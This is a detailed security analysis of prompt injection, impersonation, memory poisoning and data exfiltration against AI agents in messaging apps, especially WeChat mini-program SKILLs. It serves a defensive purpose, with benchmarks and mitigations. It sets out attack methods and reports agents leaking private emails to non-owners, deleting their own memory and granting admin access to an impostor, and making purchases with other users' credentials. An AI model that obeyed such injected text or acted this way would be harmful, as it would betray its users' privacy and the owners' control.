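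Some attacks didn't need a tool. An attacker could make Gemini read out an invented message as if it came from one of the victim's real contacts. The attacker didn't have to know a contact's name, because they could instruct Gemini to take one from the other notifications. This matters when deciding whether an agent should read messages from strangers or only from contacts, because the agent can attribute a stranger's message to a friend after reading it.

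SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a filter that looks for suspicious text, had stopped them. Google made the change on its servers, so users didn't have to update anything. They can also remove this route entirely by turning off Gemini's access to notifications. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, reported no evidence that criminals had used the technique.

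In one experiment, Invariant Labs exploited a badly designed confirmation box. The user had connected her agent to WhatsApp and to a malicious tool disguised as a fact-of-the-day service. Agents read a tool's description to learn how to use it. This tool's description contained an instruction to redirect the user's next WhatsApp message to the attacker, with her chat history attached.

The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but it changed the second time the tool started, and the agent's software didn't tell her. The attack didn't require her to ask for a fact of the day, because connecting the tool put its description in the model's input.

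The agent asked for approval before sending the message, but the approval box showed only an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". The stolen chats were far to the right in the same message, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have revealed them. The user would have had a much better chance of noticing the attack if Cursor had wrapped the text and warned that the recipient was unknown. Invariant Labs reported no response from WhatsApp or the agents' developers, and didn't measure how often the attack worked.

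### Getting the data or money out

Finally, the attacker needs a way to receive the data the agent has taken. Invariant Labs used WhatsApp, where the agent already has permission to send messages. Limiting the agent to recipients the user has chosen would block this route, but an agent can also leak data through a link.

In 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. The user talks to an agent through an app such as Telegram. The agent reads hostile text, perhaps on a web page, which makes it reply with a link to the attacker's website and add private data to the end of the address.

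The data can leave without the user clicking the link, because many messaging apps automatically fetch links to show a preview with a title and picture. The attacker's server receives the full address and records the private data in it, possibly before the user has read the reply.

OpenClaw on Telegram was vulnerable with its default settings, and users could fix this by switching off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration. PromptArmor reported no change to the default by Telegram or OpenClaw, and it asked messaging apps to let developers disable previews in particular chats. It also ran a public test for other combinations of agents and apps. *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* (Apostol) named Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio and Slack with certain bots among the vulnerable combinations.

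This attack skips the fourth stage because the agent only has to reply, so requiring approval for every tool call wouldn't stop it. The owner of a messaging app could prevent it by never fetching links written by an agent. Anyone using OpenClaw through WeChat's ClawBot should check whether WeChat fetches such links.

Agents that open web pages themselves need a separate restriction. Anthropic's Claude can open only exact addresses that the user has entered or that its search tool has returned, so an attacker can't simply tell it to add private data to an address. Willison (2026) was impressed by this design, but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

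Gemini also refused links to addresses that Google didn't recognise as safe, and seemed to refuse even safe ones with extra data attached. In SafeBreach's Zoom demonstration, the link used an accepted address that redirected the phone to the meeting. Checking only the first address therefore isn't enough if the agent follows redirects.

None of the four demonstrated attacks stole money. WeChat's payment confirmation is an obstacle to theft, but a user who looks only at the price could still miss a changed address like the one in the noodle order.

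### Attack success rates for current models

Estimating how often such attacks would succeed takes tests with many attacks, and the results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets.

One of the best sources is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on one of these contests, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models.

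Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 4.8% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most of the others, it was between 24% and 53%.

Claude's results are impressive, but the attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained an AI attacker to find new weaknesses.

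Anthropic also used an automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without an extra filter that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Version of Shade | Extra filter | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Off | 9.3% | 31 of 40 |
| Older | On | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
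| Newer | Off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Newer | On | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

The filter stopped most of the newer attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it protected only two more tasks. It would help a lot against someone who sends one message to many people, but much less against someone who keeps trying until an attack works.

The successes were also unevenly distributed across tasks. If the older attacker had had a 9.3% chance of success on every attempt, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all 40 tasks. But it failed all 200 attempts on each of nine tasks. An average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks that are easy to attack, and testers should look for those.

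The 56.9% figure does not apply directly to a messaging agent, for two reasons. First, Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 tasks, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. Second, a separate safety system, meant to prevent misuse of Claude for hacking, had sent many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the newer attacker's successes without the extra filter came through that model. Super-apps that switch between models could have the same problem, so their developers need to test every model that might answer.

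Attacks succeeded much less often in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 0.07% of attempts, on two of 14 tasks. In a browser test with ten attempts at each of 110 tasks, no attack succeeded with Anthropic's full protections on, which check both incoming text and outgoing actions. However, the browser test used a fixed set of attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model.

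PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* has November 2026 results for newer models. It tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with five attempts per test.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Meta Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 30.5% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 37.1% |
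| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The margins of error range from about two to seven percentage points, so small differences mean little. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has some interest in finding high rates. The 10.0% for Fable 5.2 and the figure for Fable 5.1 come from different tests, so they don't show that Fable 5.2 is less secure.

PromptArmor's list includes no Tencent model. Even if it did, the result wouldn't settle how secure Xiaowei is, because the rate of successful attacks also depends on what Xiaowei reads, which tools it can use and which filters Tencent has put around it. A useful test would use the real product and give the attacker hundreds of attempts.

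## Handling group chats

In a group chat of 200 people, an agent may read messages from many people other than its user, and they differ in what they are allowed to decide and know. The organiser of a dinner can change the restaurant, but a guest's cousin who has just joined the chat can't. An employee's colleagues may be told that she is away on Thursday, but not that she has a hospital appointment.

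Language models are poorly prepared for group chats. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to training data in which a single "user" gives all the instructions. The models tested had no separate roles for different people, so the researchers put everyone's messages in the user role and labelled each with the sender's name. A group member might be able to impersonate another by typing that person's name in the same format.

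### Private and shared agents

A private agent works for one member of the group. For example, Xiaowei works this way when Lin selects "Ask Xiaowei" in a group chat and asks what she missed. Only Lin gives it instructions and sees its answer. It can still fail if it follows instructions in another member's message, or if it reports one person's suggestion as the group's decision. If it also posts in the group for Lin, it can reveal her private information to the other members.

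A shared agent, such as a Telegram bot or an OpenClaw agent on a team's chat server, answers the whole group. It has to determine whose instructions to follow. Its answers go to every member, and its memory may mix notes about many people. Tencent avoids these problems by limiting ClawBot to one-to-one chats.

### Orders from people without authority

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of shared agents going wrong. They put six OpenClaw agents on Discord, a chat service, and gave them email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual computers. Four agents ran on the Kimi K2.5 model and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, the person who had set it up. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

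The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, unless a request looked obviously harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some emails. Ash gave him a list of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email.

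The researchers wanted to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. Their agents also had no restrictions on tools, which gave them far more freedom than Xiaowei has.

Yang and colleagues measured this in simulated workplaces with 26 models. In one test, the model guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database, that only some people may see. Unauthorised people try to obtain it over ten rounds by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing protected, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they ask for.

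GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy but only 60.4% for utility, because it refused many people who had a right to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1% for privacy and 84.1% for utility, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1% and 92.9%. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score was 99.7% after the first round, so a test with one message per attacker would have missed nearly all of its leaks.

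Testing an agent in a one-to-one chat isn't a good substitute either. In a rerun of the test on four older models, each model was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of these conversations, but it never leaked when legitimate users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in group chats, where its privacy score fell about three times as far as it did alone with the attacker.

### Posing as the organiser or the owner

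An attacker can also impersonate someone the agent trusts. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Chris, the owner of an AI agent called Ash. Ash detected the impersonation because the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed, and it refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted the researcher as Chris. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

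Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions, so that it can check the ID in every channel. It would be safer for ordinary code to do this check before the message reaches the model. The company that runs a super-app can easily do this for a built-in agent, but a phone assistant that sees only display names can't.

The ID identifies the account, but the software must also determine what that account may decide. Job titles are a poor guide to this authority. When Yang and colleagues gave the most junior titles the highest authority and told the models so, three of four models handled the reversal, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points. In a group of friends, the organiser may be whoever started the vote.

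### Booking the restaurant the group chose

Huxiu's *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026), a commentary on WeChat's plans, gives the example of a user asking the agent to book a table for six at the restaurant most of the group picked. Suppose Lin makes this request after her friends have chosen Lotus House by four votes to two. Shortly before her request, a stranger joined through a forwarded invitation, copied Lin's name and picture, and wrote that everyone had agreed on Golden Court, which required a 600-yuan deposit.

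An agent that takes the latest message as the decision would fill in a booking at Golden Court. Lin still has to confirm the payment, but if she expects a deposit, she may not notice the change of restaurant. A record of who sent what would catch it:

| Time | Sender's account | Message | What the record stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Lin | Asks the group to choose Lotus House or Harbour Grill | Lin is the organiser; two options; six voters |
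| 18:05–18:20 | Lin, Mei, Jun, Hao | Lotus House | Four votes |
| 18:10–18:25 | Bo, Yan | Harbour Grill | Two votes |
| 18:40 | New account, joined at 18:35, calling itself "Lin" | Says the group has switched to Golden Court, with a deposit | No vote and no change, because the sender is neither a voter nor the organiser |

Code outside the model keeps the record and compares it with the order. Golden Court wasn't an option, so the code stops the order and sends Lin a question. The deposit needs a separate check because the attacker could change the amount or the receiving account without changing the restaurant. Those details should come from the restaurant's own booking page, never from a chat message.

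The record can't detect an account takeover, but it limits the damage unless the attacker controls Lin's account, which would let them change everything. An attacker who controls Mei's account can change her vote, which produces a tie, and the agent should then ask Lin.

Letting the model count votes from memory would be risky. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tested leading memory systems on questions about group conversations. The best system answered 46.0% correctly overall, but only 27.1% of those where a fact had changed, as it would when a friend changes her vote. A poll with buttons would be more reliable than free text, because code can count button presses, but a model has to interpret a reply like "same as Mei".

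### Private facts that move between chats

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by repeating in a group what it learned elsewhere. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested this with 562 invented workplace conversations in English. An assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20 and has notes from her private conversations with colleagues. A colleague then asks it a question in the group, perhaps about her schedule. If she is ill, a good answer would say that she can't take extra work this week but leave out the illness.

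One study compared group conversations with matching one-to-one ones, and in both cases told the models who shouldn't receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 27% of the group conversations and 14% of the one-to-one ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 23% and 10%. Without this warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49% of all the group conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. Newer models may do better.

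Strict privacy instructions reduced both rates to about 9%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66% for GPT-5.5 and from 75% to 66% for Gemini. Making the models reason through the privacy question in explicit steps gave a better tradeoff for Gemini, which leaked in 18% of conversations but stayed almost as useful as before. Instructions can also backfire. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) found that teaching agents to describe sensitive facts in more general terms made them discuss those facts more.

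The two models often leaked information even though they had passed separate tests on whether the group should receive it. Keeping the information out of the model's input is therefore safer than relying on the model to withhold it.

An agent shared by several people needs to keep their memories separate. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested agents with a shared memory built from 763 past logins by 99 simulated users. When an agent needed to log in to an app for one user, the memory supplied someone else's login for that app 84.7% of the time. The agents rarely used it. But when the researchers replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as hers, seven models used it in 80–94% of runs. Some then changed the other person's account, and in one run an agent bought earbuds with the account owner's saved card.

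Writing the owner's name into each memory entry cut this misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, but each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was correct. Entering the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from the account system, not the chat. Labeling entries this way also leaves the other person's password in the model's input, and only a separate store for each user removed it.

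### Planted notes that act later

A message can cause harm long after the group has forgotten it. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a workplace chat with useful project details and a claim that updates for leadership should also go to a certain support channel. If the agent saves this claim as a team rule, it may send later updates to a channel the attacker favours.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the AI agent Ash to write a "constitution" for a Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash then removed people from the server. Saving a link is especially dangerous because the linked document can change after it has been checked.

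Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured how long such notes last. They hid instructions in the emails, web pages and documents that an agent read for its user. Some attacks tried to add a note to its memory, others a task to its schedule. The researchers then started five fresh sessions, without the attacker, and counted how often the agent carried out the planted instruction. These are shares of all attempted attacks:

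| Model | Saved the memory note | Acted on it in the fifth session | Saved the scheduled task | Ran it in the fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 25% | 11% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 36% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 42% | 93% | 70% |

Agents usually kept following an instruction once they had saved it. GLM-5 acted on fewer memory notes because it asked the user to confirm unfamiliar recipients and skipped the action if the user didn't reply.

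Defences worked mainly by stopping the agent from saving the instruction. A general warning about memory stopped Claude from saving any memory notes but made Qwen save more. When Xu and colleagues told agents that they could inspect their memory and delete suspicious entries, no agent deleted anything. An agent in a group chat should therefore not save notes from other people's messages unless its user approves them.

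Testers also need to follow an attack across sessions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction could still be vulnerable to attacks that took effect later.

Companies already try to plant notes in the memory of real users' assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies, over 60 days. The companies hid the prompts behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, to make the assistant remember them as a trusted source. They were legitimate businesses seeking publicity, and the prompts' success varied between assistants. A group chat would give companies another route, since one post could reach many members' agents.

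### Group settings and their costs

| Setting | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only when a member mentions the agent | Replies set off by any passing message | No unprompted reminders or corrections |
| Accept orders only from named accounts | Orders from new members and impostors | Others must wait for the organiser |
| Keep a separate memory for each group | Leaks and planted notes that cross between groups | Lin has to mention her allergy in every group |

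Requiring a mention before an agent answers controls when it runs, but not what it reads. If a mention makes the agent fetch the last fifty messages, it will read all of them, including any from an attacker. Meta AI in WhatsApp avoids this with a stricter limit, seeing only what people send it. However, an agent with that limit couldn't count a group's votes for a restaurant unless someone sent them to it.

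Software has to enforce group chat settings, because an agent may not follow its own rules. During one argument, an agent named Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still answered whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to mute the chat.

Accepting orders from only one person can make an agent more useful as well as safer. Yang and colleagues had four models schedule meetings, first by talking to all the participants and then through a single organiser who knew everyone's calendar. Success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher with the organiser. In a real group, though, someone would first have to collect the calendar information.

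The agent should still be able to read what the other members write. In a different test, the researchers removed requests from people with less authority before they reached the model. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15 points but didn't help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the filter also removed useful context. In the restaurant example, Bo can't order the agent to book a table, but the agent needs to read his vote.

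*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its software sets each person's permissions before the model runs, prepares each person's answer separately and blocks answers that contain protected text. In the salary-database type of test, the scoring found no leaks with any of the four models tried. However, the filter and the scoring both searched for the same listed words, so an answer that revealed a salary in other words could pass both. With DeepSeek, the share of authorised requests that succeeded also rose, from 60% to 99%.

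## Checking mini-programs as tools and as sources of text

After Lin's friends choose Lotus House, her agent books the table through the restaurant's mini-program. The mini-program is a tool, because its code determines what the booking request does. It is also a source of untrusted text, because the menus, reviews and replies it returns go into the model's input. Both the code and the text therefore need checking, since a mini-program with safe code can still return hostile text written by a customer.

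WeChat's agent can use a mini-program in automatic mode or developer mode, both of which Tencent announced on 8 June 2026. Developers have to opt in and can use the two modes together, as The Beijing News (2026) reported in *小程序开发者可接入微信AI，但需主动授权*. Opting in gives the agent permission to use the mini-program but does not show that the mini-program is safe, and a dishonest developer has good reason to opt in.

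### Automatic mode

In automatic mode, the developer only has to give permission. When the developer submits the mini-program's source code for review, WeChat reads it, analyses the pages and lets the agent operate them. The service terms, which 虎嗅 quoted in June, also let WeChat generate skills from the code for the agent to call.

The same article describes how this might work, based on papers by WeChat's AI team. One model finds the right button on a screenshot, another predicts what tapping it will do, and a third, the weakest of the three, compares the screen before and after the tap. The papers don't prove that Xiaowei uses these models, but if it does, the weakness matters for security because the agent might miss a small change on a crowded page, such as a different address on an order form.

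WeChat can read a mini-program's source code to look for suspicious behaviour, such as a noodle shop's mini-program asking for the user's contacts. But much of what the agent will read isn't in the code. A restaurant's mini-program downloads its menu, prices and reviews from the restaurant's server when someone opens the page.

The developer also doesn't give WeChat a list of what the agent is supposed to do. Any button on a page could become an action, including one that cancels an order or deletes an account.

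### Developer mode

In developer mode, the developer writes a package called a SKILL, which tells the agent what the mini-program can do and how to use it. A tutorial from CloudBase, Tencent's cloud service for developers, builds one for weather forecasts. These are the main parts:

| Part | What it does | Does the model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL file | Describes in ordinary language when to use the skill and when not to | Yes |
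| Function list | Names each function and describes its inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Functions ("atomic interfaces") | Do the work, such as fetching a forecast | No, but it reads the text they return |
| Cards ("atomic components") | Show the result to the user | No, but they can send messages to the agent |

Suppose Lin asks for a table at Lotus House. WeChat's servers load the restaurant's SKILL, and the model picks a function and fills in the inputs. Lin's phone runs the function, which contacts the restaurant's server. The reply goes back to the model, which decides what to do next, and the phone displays a card with the booking. The developer writes the functions and cards, but CloudBase (2026) explains that the model decides which function to call, what inputs to give it and when to show the card.

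The functions and cards run on the phone in a separate environment from the ordinary mini-program. According to Tencent's documentation, functions, ordinary cards and cards with live updates each have their own permissions and can't share global variables. Under the June version of WeChat's *API 支持列表*, the list of what each part may call, functions could log the user in, contact servers and request the user's location or phone number. Ordinary cards could download files from a server, but they couldn't log the user in, send ordinary web requests or ask for the user's location or phone number. Tencent has since taken payments and several other powers away from functions.

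This separation, often called a sandbox, limits the damage from malicious code. It does much less against malicious text, because the model runs outside the sandbox and reads its output. A card can also open a half-screen page outside the sandbox, in the ordinary mini-program environment with some restrictions, so reviewers have to check that page as well.

### What each mode lets WeChat check

| | Automatic mode | Developer mode |
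|---|---|---|
| Before release | Source code and page layout | Source code, instructions, function descriptions and declared inputs |
| While the agent works | Which pages it opens and what it taps | Which functions it calls and with what inputs |
| Limit WeChat can enforce | Blocking certain pages or buttons, if it can identify them | Only declared functions, with inputs in the declared format |
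| What review before release can't cover | Text that arrives later from the server | Text that arrives later from the server |

Developer mode is easier to secure because WeChat can compare what the agent does with a declared list. 虎嗅 reported that the agent can't call anything the developer hasn't authorised. This protection is weaker if the developer also turns on automatic mode, because the agent may be able to reach the same service through the mini-program's pages. A reviewer who has approved a SKILL with no cancellation function should still check whether the agent can tap the cancel button.

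WeChat has opened developer mode for review, according to its notice on the November updates, carried in Eastmoney's *微信：11月更新了10大功能* (2026), published on 7 December. Developers evaluate their own SKILL, submit the code for review, and then release it to a gradually growing share of users. WeChat keeps scoring the SKILL after release and uses the results to widen the rollout or remove the SKILL.

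It is less clear how much of this concerns security. According to TMTPost's *小微灰度的第130天*, from October, a SKILL needs at least 80 points each for service delivery, user experience and performance, and 60 for its coverage of different situations. None of these scores measures resistance to attacks, though the code review may check for that separately. TMTPost labels the article as AI-generated, so its details about WeChat's rules are worth confirming.

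### Instructions from a hostile developer

A mini-program's developer can instruct the model directly through the SKILL file and function descriptions, which the model is supposed to follow. A stranger who messages Lin has to get the model to mistake the message for an instruction. When Invariant Labs attacked a WhatsApp agent, instructions that worked in a tool's description failed in a chat message.

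A dishonest developer could use a function's description to collect private data. Suppose the developer of a restaurant's booking function adds an input called "background" and writes in the description that the model should fill it with a summary of the user's recent conversation, so that the restaurant can prepare for the visit. The model writes the summary, and the function sends it to the restaurant's server with the booking. The code stays within its sandbox, which allows it to contact that server.

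Strict input formats would prevent much of this. TMTPost reports that WeChat wants developers to identify shops and drinks by number instead of in ordinary language. This is meant to stop the model from guessing which drink the user meant, but a field that accepts only a shop number also can't hold the user's chat history. Not every field can be restricted this way. CloudBase's own weather example accepts a place name as free text, and a booking may need a note about an allergy.

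The SKILL file and function descriptions are the easiest to review of all the text a mini-program can give the model, because they are part of the submitted package and WeChat can read them in full before release. A reviewer should check whether the service needs each input and whether each instruction concerns the developer's own service, which would rule out, for example, a noodle shop's instructions on how the agent should handle the user's messages.

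### Hostile text in a function's reply

A function's reply usually comes from the developer's server after the mini-program has been reviewed. In CloudBase's tutorial, the reply has a text field for the model and a structured data field for the card. The text field is meant to guide the rest of the conversation, so it normally contains directions for the model. A malicious developer, or a criminal who has broken into an honest developer's server, could use this field to attack the agent.

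According to TMTPost's article, WeChat's model gives the most weight to replies, less to descriptions of inputs and the least to the overall instructions in the SKILL file. If so, the text that most influences the model is text that WeChat can't read in advance. Invariant Labs' results with a different agent suggest the opposite, so testers should put the same instruction in each place and see where Xiaowei follows it.

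Even without an attack, the wording of a mini-program's reply can affect whether the agent waits for the user's confirmation. The article warns developers not to return a bare command to display a card, because the model may then skip that confirmation. Instead, the reply should report that the order has been found and tell the model to show the card and wait for the user's tap. An attacker might word a reply to make the agent skip this step, so code has to enforce any confirmation that matters, as it seems to do for the later payment step.

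In July, Tencent gave functions another way to direct the agent by letting a reply include a field that names the next function to run. This could improve security, because an honest developer can use it to ensure that a booking is checked before the agent submits it. But it also lets the server's reply determine the agent's next action. WeChat should accept only functions from the same SKILL, and an attacker who controls the reply shouldn't be able to use the field to skip a confirmation.

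Cards can also send text to the agent. In Tencent's diagram of a coffee order, when the user taps a card's confirmation button, the AI receives the same kind of message as it did for her original request. Because developers write the cards, they may be able to choose words that the model mistakes for the user's. In WeChat's June list, a card could share something with a friend only after a tap, but the list included no such condition for sending the agent a follow-up message.

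A tester should build a card that tries to send such a message as soon as the card appears. Even if WeChat requires a tap, a button labeled "See menu" could send the agent an instruction to place an order. An origin label, which records who wrote a piece of text and is stored outside the model, would let WeChat treat the card's message as the developer's words instead of the user's.

### Customer reviews and product names

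An honest developer's mini-program can still deliver an attack, because other people write much of the text it displays. On a shopping or food delivery platform, sellers name the products and customers write reviews. They can add text at any time, and WeChat's review of the mini-program does not cover it.

Suppose Lin asks for a good noodle shop nearby, and the delivery mini-program returns five shops with their latest reviews. One review, written by a rival's friend and addressed to AI assistants, says the other four shops have closed. If the model treats this as fact, it recommends the wrong shop. If the agent can also place orders or send messages, an attacker can use a review to try to trigger those actions too.

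Product names are easy to overlook because they look like simple data. In *What WeChat Knows* (2025), a study of the data WeChat records, Wang, Lin and colleagues captured the name of a pair of shoes on a shopping mini-program. The name was more than 20 words long in English translation and included the brand, several adjectives, the colour and the size. A seller could fit a sentence of instructions into a name that long, and a length limit strict enough to prevent this would also reject many genuine products.

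In developer mode, a careful developer can keep most of this away from the model. The function can return only a count of five shops to the model and send their names and reviews to the card, where Lin can read them. This works when she is choosing from a list, but not when she asks which shop's broth customers like best, because the model then has to read the reviews. WeChat could instead have a model with no access to tools read them and return only a shop's number in the list. That model could still pick the wrong shop, but a review couldn't make it send a message.

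Automatic mode makes this harder because the agent works from pages designed for people. One screen may show the shop's name, the reviews, an advertisement and the order button, and the agent has to look at the screen to find the button.

### Changes after approval

A developer can also wait until after the review to attack. Changing the submitted package normally requires submitting a new version, but changing the server's replies doesn't. The server can send harmless replies while WeChat is testing and hostile ones a month later, or send hostile ones only to a few users so that a spot check is unlikely to find them. Invariant Labs' malicious tool similarly changed its description the second time it started.

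Mini-programs can also include plugins written by other developers. The 2023 paper *Potential Risks Arising from the Absence of Signature Verification in Miniapp Plugins* covers the potential risks of not verifying these plugins' signatures. Signature verification is a cryptographic check that software is what its developer released. Without it, there is less assurance that a mini-program loads the plugin it was built to use.

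Tencent is well placed to notice such changes. Wang and colleagues decrypted the data WeChat sent to its own servers while they used 104 popular mini-programs. They found detailed browsing data, including pages viewed and searches typed, in 76.0% of the network recordings. Neither users nor developers could opt out. This collection is bad for privacy, but it would also let Tencent detect when a restaurant's mini-program starts returning strange text.

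In *Don't Trust the Super-App*, Priyanka, Ortwein and colleagues (2026) found that MAX, a Russian super-app, could capture the screens of mini-programs, read and change their stored data, and alter their code while they ran. These powers come from the general design of super-apps, not from a bug in MAX. Tencent would therefore have no technical difficulty inspecting what a mini-program shows the agent, but more inspection also means more surveillance of users.

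Alipay already has a version of this check. Its *Dynamic resource report* describes inspecting a mini-program's changing content and live interactions, with people and an AI system each assessing the risk. WeChat's continued scoring of SKILLs could serve the same purpose if it covers the text that functions return as well as how well they perform.

### One mini-program steering another

WeChat runs each mini-program's code in a separate environment, but this separation doesn't extend to the model's input. If Lin asks for cinema tickets and then dinner in the same conversation, the cinema's reply may still be in the input when the model orders the food.

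1. The cinema's function returns the tickets and a note that the customer's deliveries should go to the cinema's collection desk.
2. The model keeps the note as part of the conversation.
3. Lin asks for noodles from Lotus House.
4. The model fills in the restaurant's order with the collection desk as the address.
5. The restaurant's function receives a valid address and submits the order.

The cinema's mini-program never contacted the restaurant's, so a log of traffic between mini-programs would not reveal the attack. Checking each mini-program separately might also miss it, because the cinema's ticketing and the restaurant's ordering both work correctly.

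Businesses might try something similar for ordinary commercial reasons. A hotel could use its reply to describe a rival booking service as unreliable, or to ask the agent to remember the hotel as the user's favourite. The companies that Microsoft caught planting notes in assistants' memories were legitimate businesses.

WeChat could start a fresh model session for each mini-program and carry over only the values the next one needs, such as the time the film ends. This would be less convenient, because the restaurant's mini-program couldn't use a helpful detail that WeChat didn't carry over. WeChat should also load a SKILL's instructions only when the user's task needs them. Otherwise a malicious SKILL could influence tasks that never use it, as Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day tool did. Tencent's diagram shows the AI loading a SKILL after the user makes a request, which is better than loading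 every SKILL at the start.

### Older weaknesses in mini-programs

Researchers found serious flaws in mini-programs before agents began using them. An attacker could use some of these flaws to redirect an agent's order without fooling the model.

| Weakness | Published | Method | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity confusion | 2022 | Study of the access checks in 47 super-apps | Weak checks across all 47 | The researchers reported the flaws and helped companies fix them |
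| Forged requests | 2022 | Scan of about 2.57 million WeChat mini-programs | 50,281 of 52,394 that communicated with others didn't check the sender | Each developer has to add the check |
| Leaked keys | 2023 | Search of 110,993 unpacked WeChat mini-programs | 36,425 contained their secret key | WeChat tightened its rules, but most of the old keys still worked |

Identity confusion arises because a phone's operating system treats a super-app and all its mini-programs as one app, so the super-app has to work out which mini-program is making a sensitive request. Lei Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identity Confusion in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems*, found that super-apps did this by checking a web domain, a mini-program's ID or a special capability, and that attackers could get around the checks. The consequences included tampering with users' financial accounts and installing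 malware on their phones.

With an agent involved, the platform has to check the identity of one more party. When a function requests Lin's phone number, WeChat has to verify which mini-program is making the request and whether Lin asked for something that requires the number. Checking the mini-program's ID shows only which mini-program is making the request.

One mini-program can open another and pass it data. If the receiving mini-program doesn't check the sender's ID, an attacker could forge a request containing false data, for instance to get goods without paying, as Yuqing Yang, Yue Zhang and Zhiqiang Lin showed in *Cross Miniapp Request Forgery* (2022). About 96% of the WeChat mini-programs that exchanged data lacked this check. Only 2% of the mini-programs scanned exchanged data at all, and a missing check doesn't always lead to a usable attack. But agents could make such exchanges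 more common by carrying data from one service to the next.

The leaked keys are the app secrets that a mini-program's server uses to prove its identity to WeChat. Developers are supposed to keep them on the server, but many left them in code that anyone can download. Someone who finds a key can pose as the mini-program. *Measuring the Leakage and Exploitability of Authentication Secrets in Super-apps* (2023) found keys in 32.8% of successfully unpacked WeChat mini-programs, compared with 112 of 10,000 (1.1%) on Baidu. *Don't Leak Your Keys* (2023) found them in 40,880 of about 3.45 million WeChat mini-programs, or 1.2%. The studies used different samples and methods, so neither WeChat figure is a safe estimate for the whole platform.

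The follow-up is more worrying than either percentage, because 99.6% of the 36,425 keys from the 2021 sample still worked in 2023, even though WeChat took action against leaked keys that year. Developers could have limited the damage by telling WeChat to accept their key only from certain internet addresses, but only 33 of the 110,993 mini-programs had this protection. Developers could easily leave an optional security setting for SKILLs unused too.

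Some protections did apply to every mini-program without developers having to turn them on. In 2020, China's national cybersecurity centre reported that 60% of the 50 banking mini-programs it examined sent user data without encryption. WeChat later required web requests to pass through its own system, where it can enforce encryption and control which outside servers a mini-program contacts.

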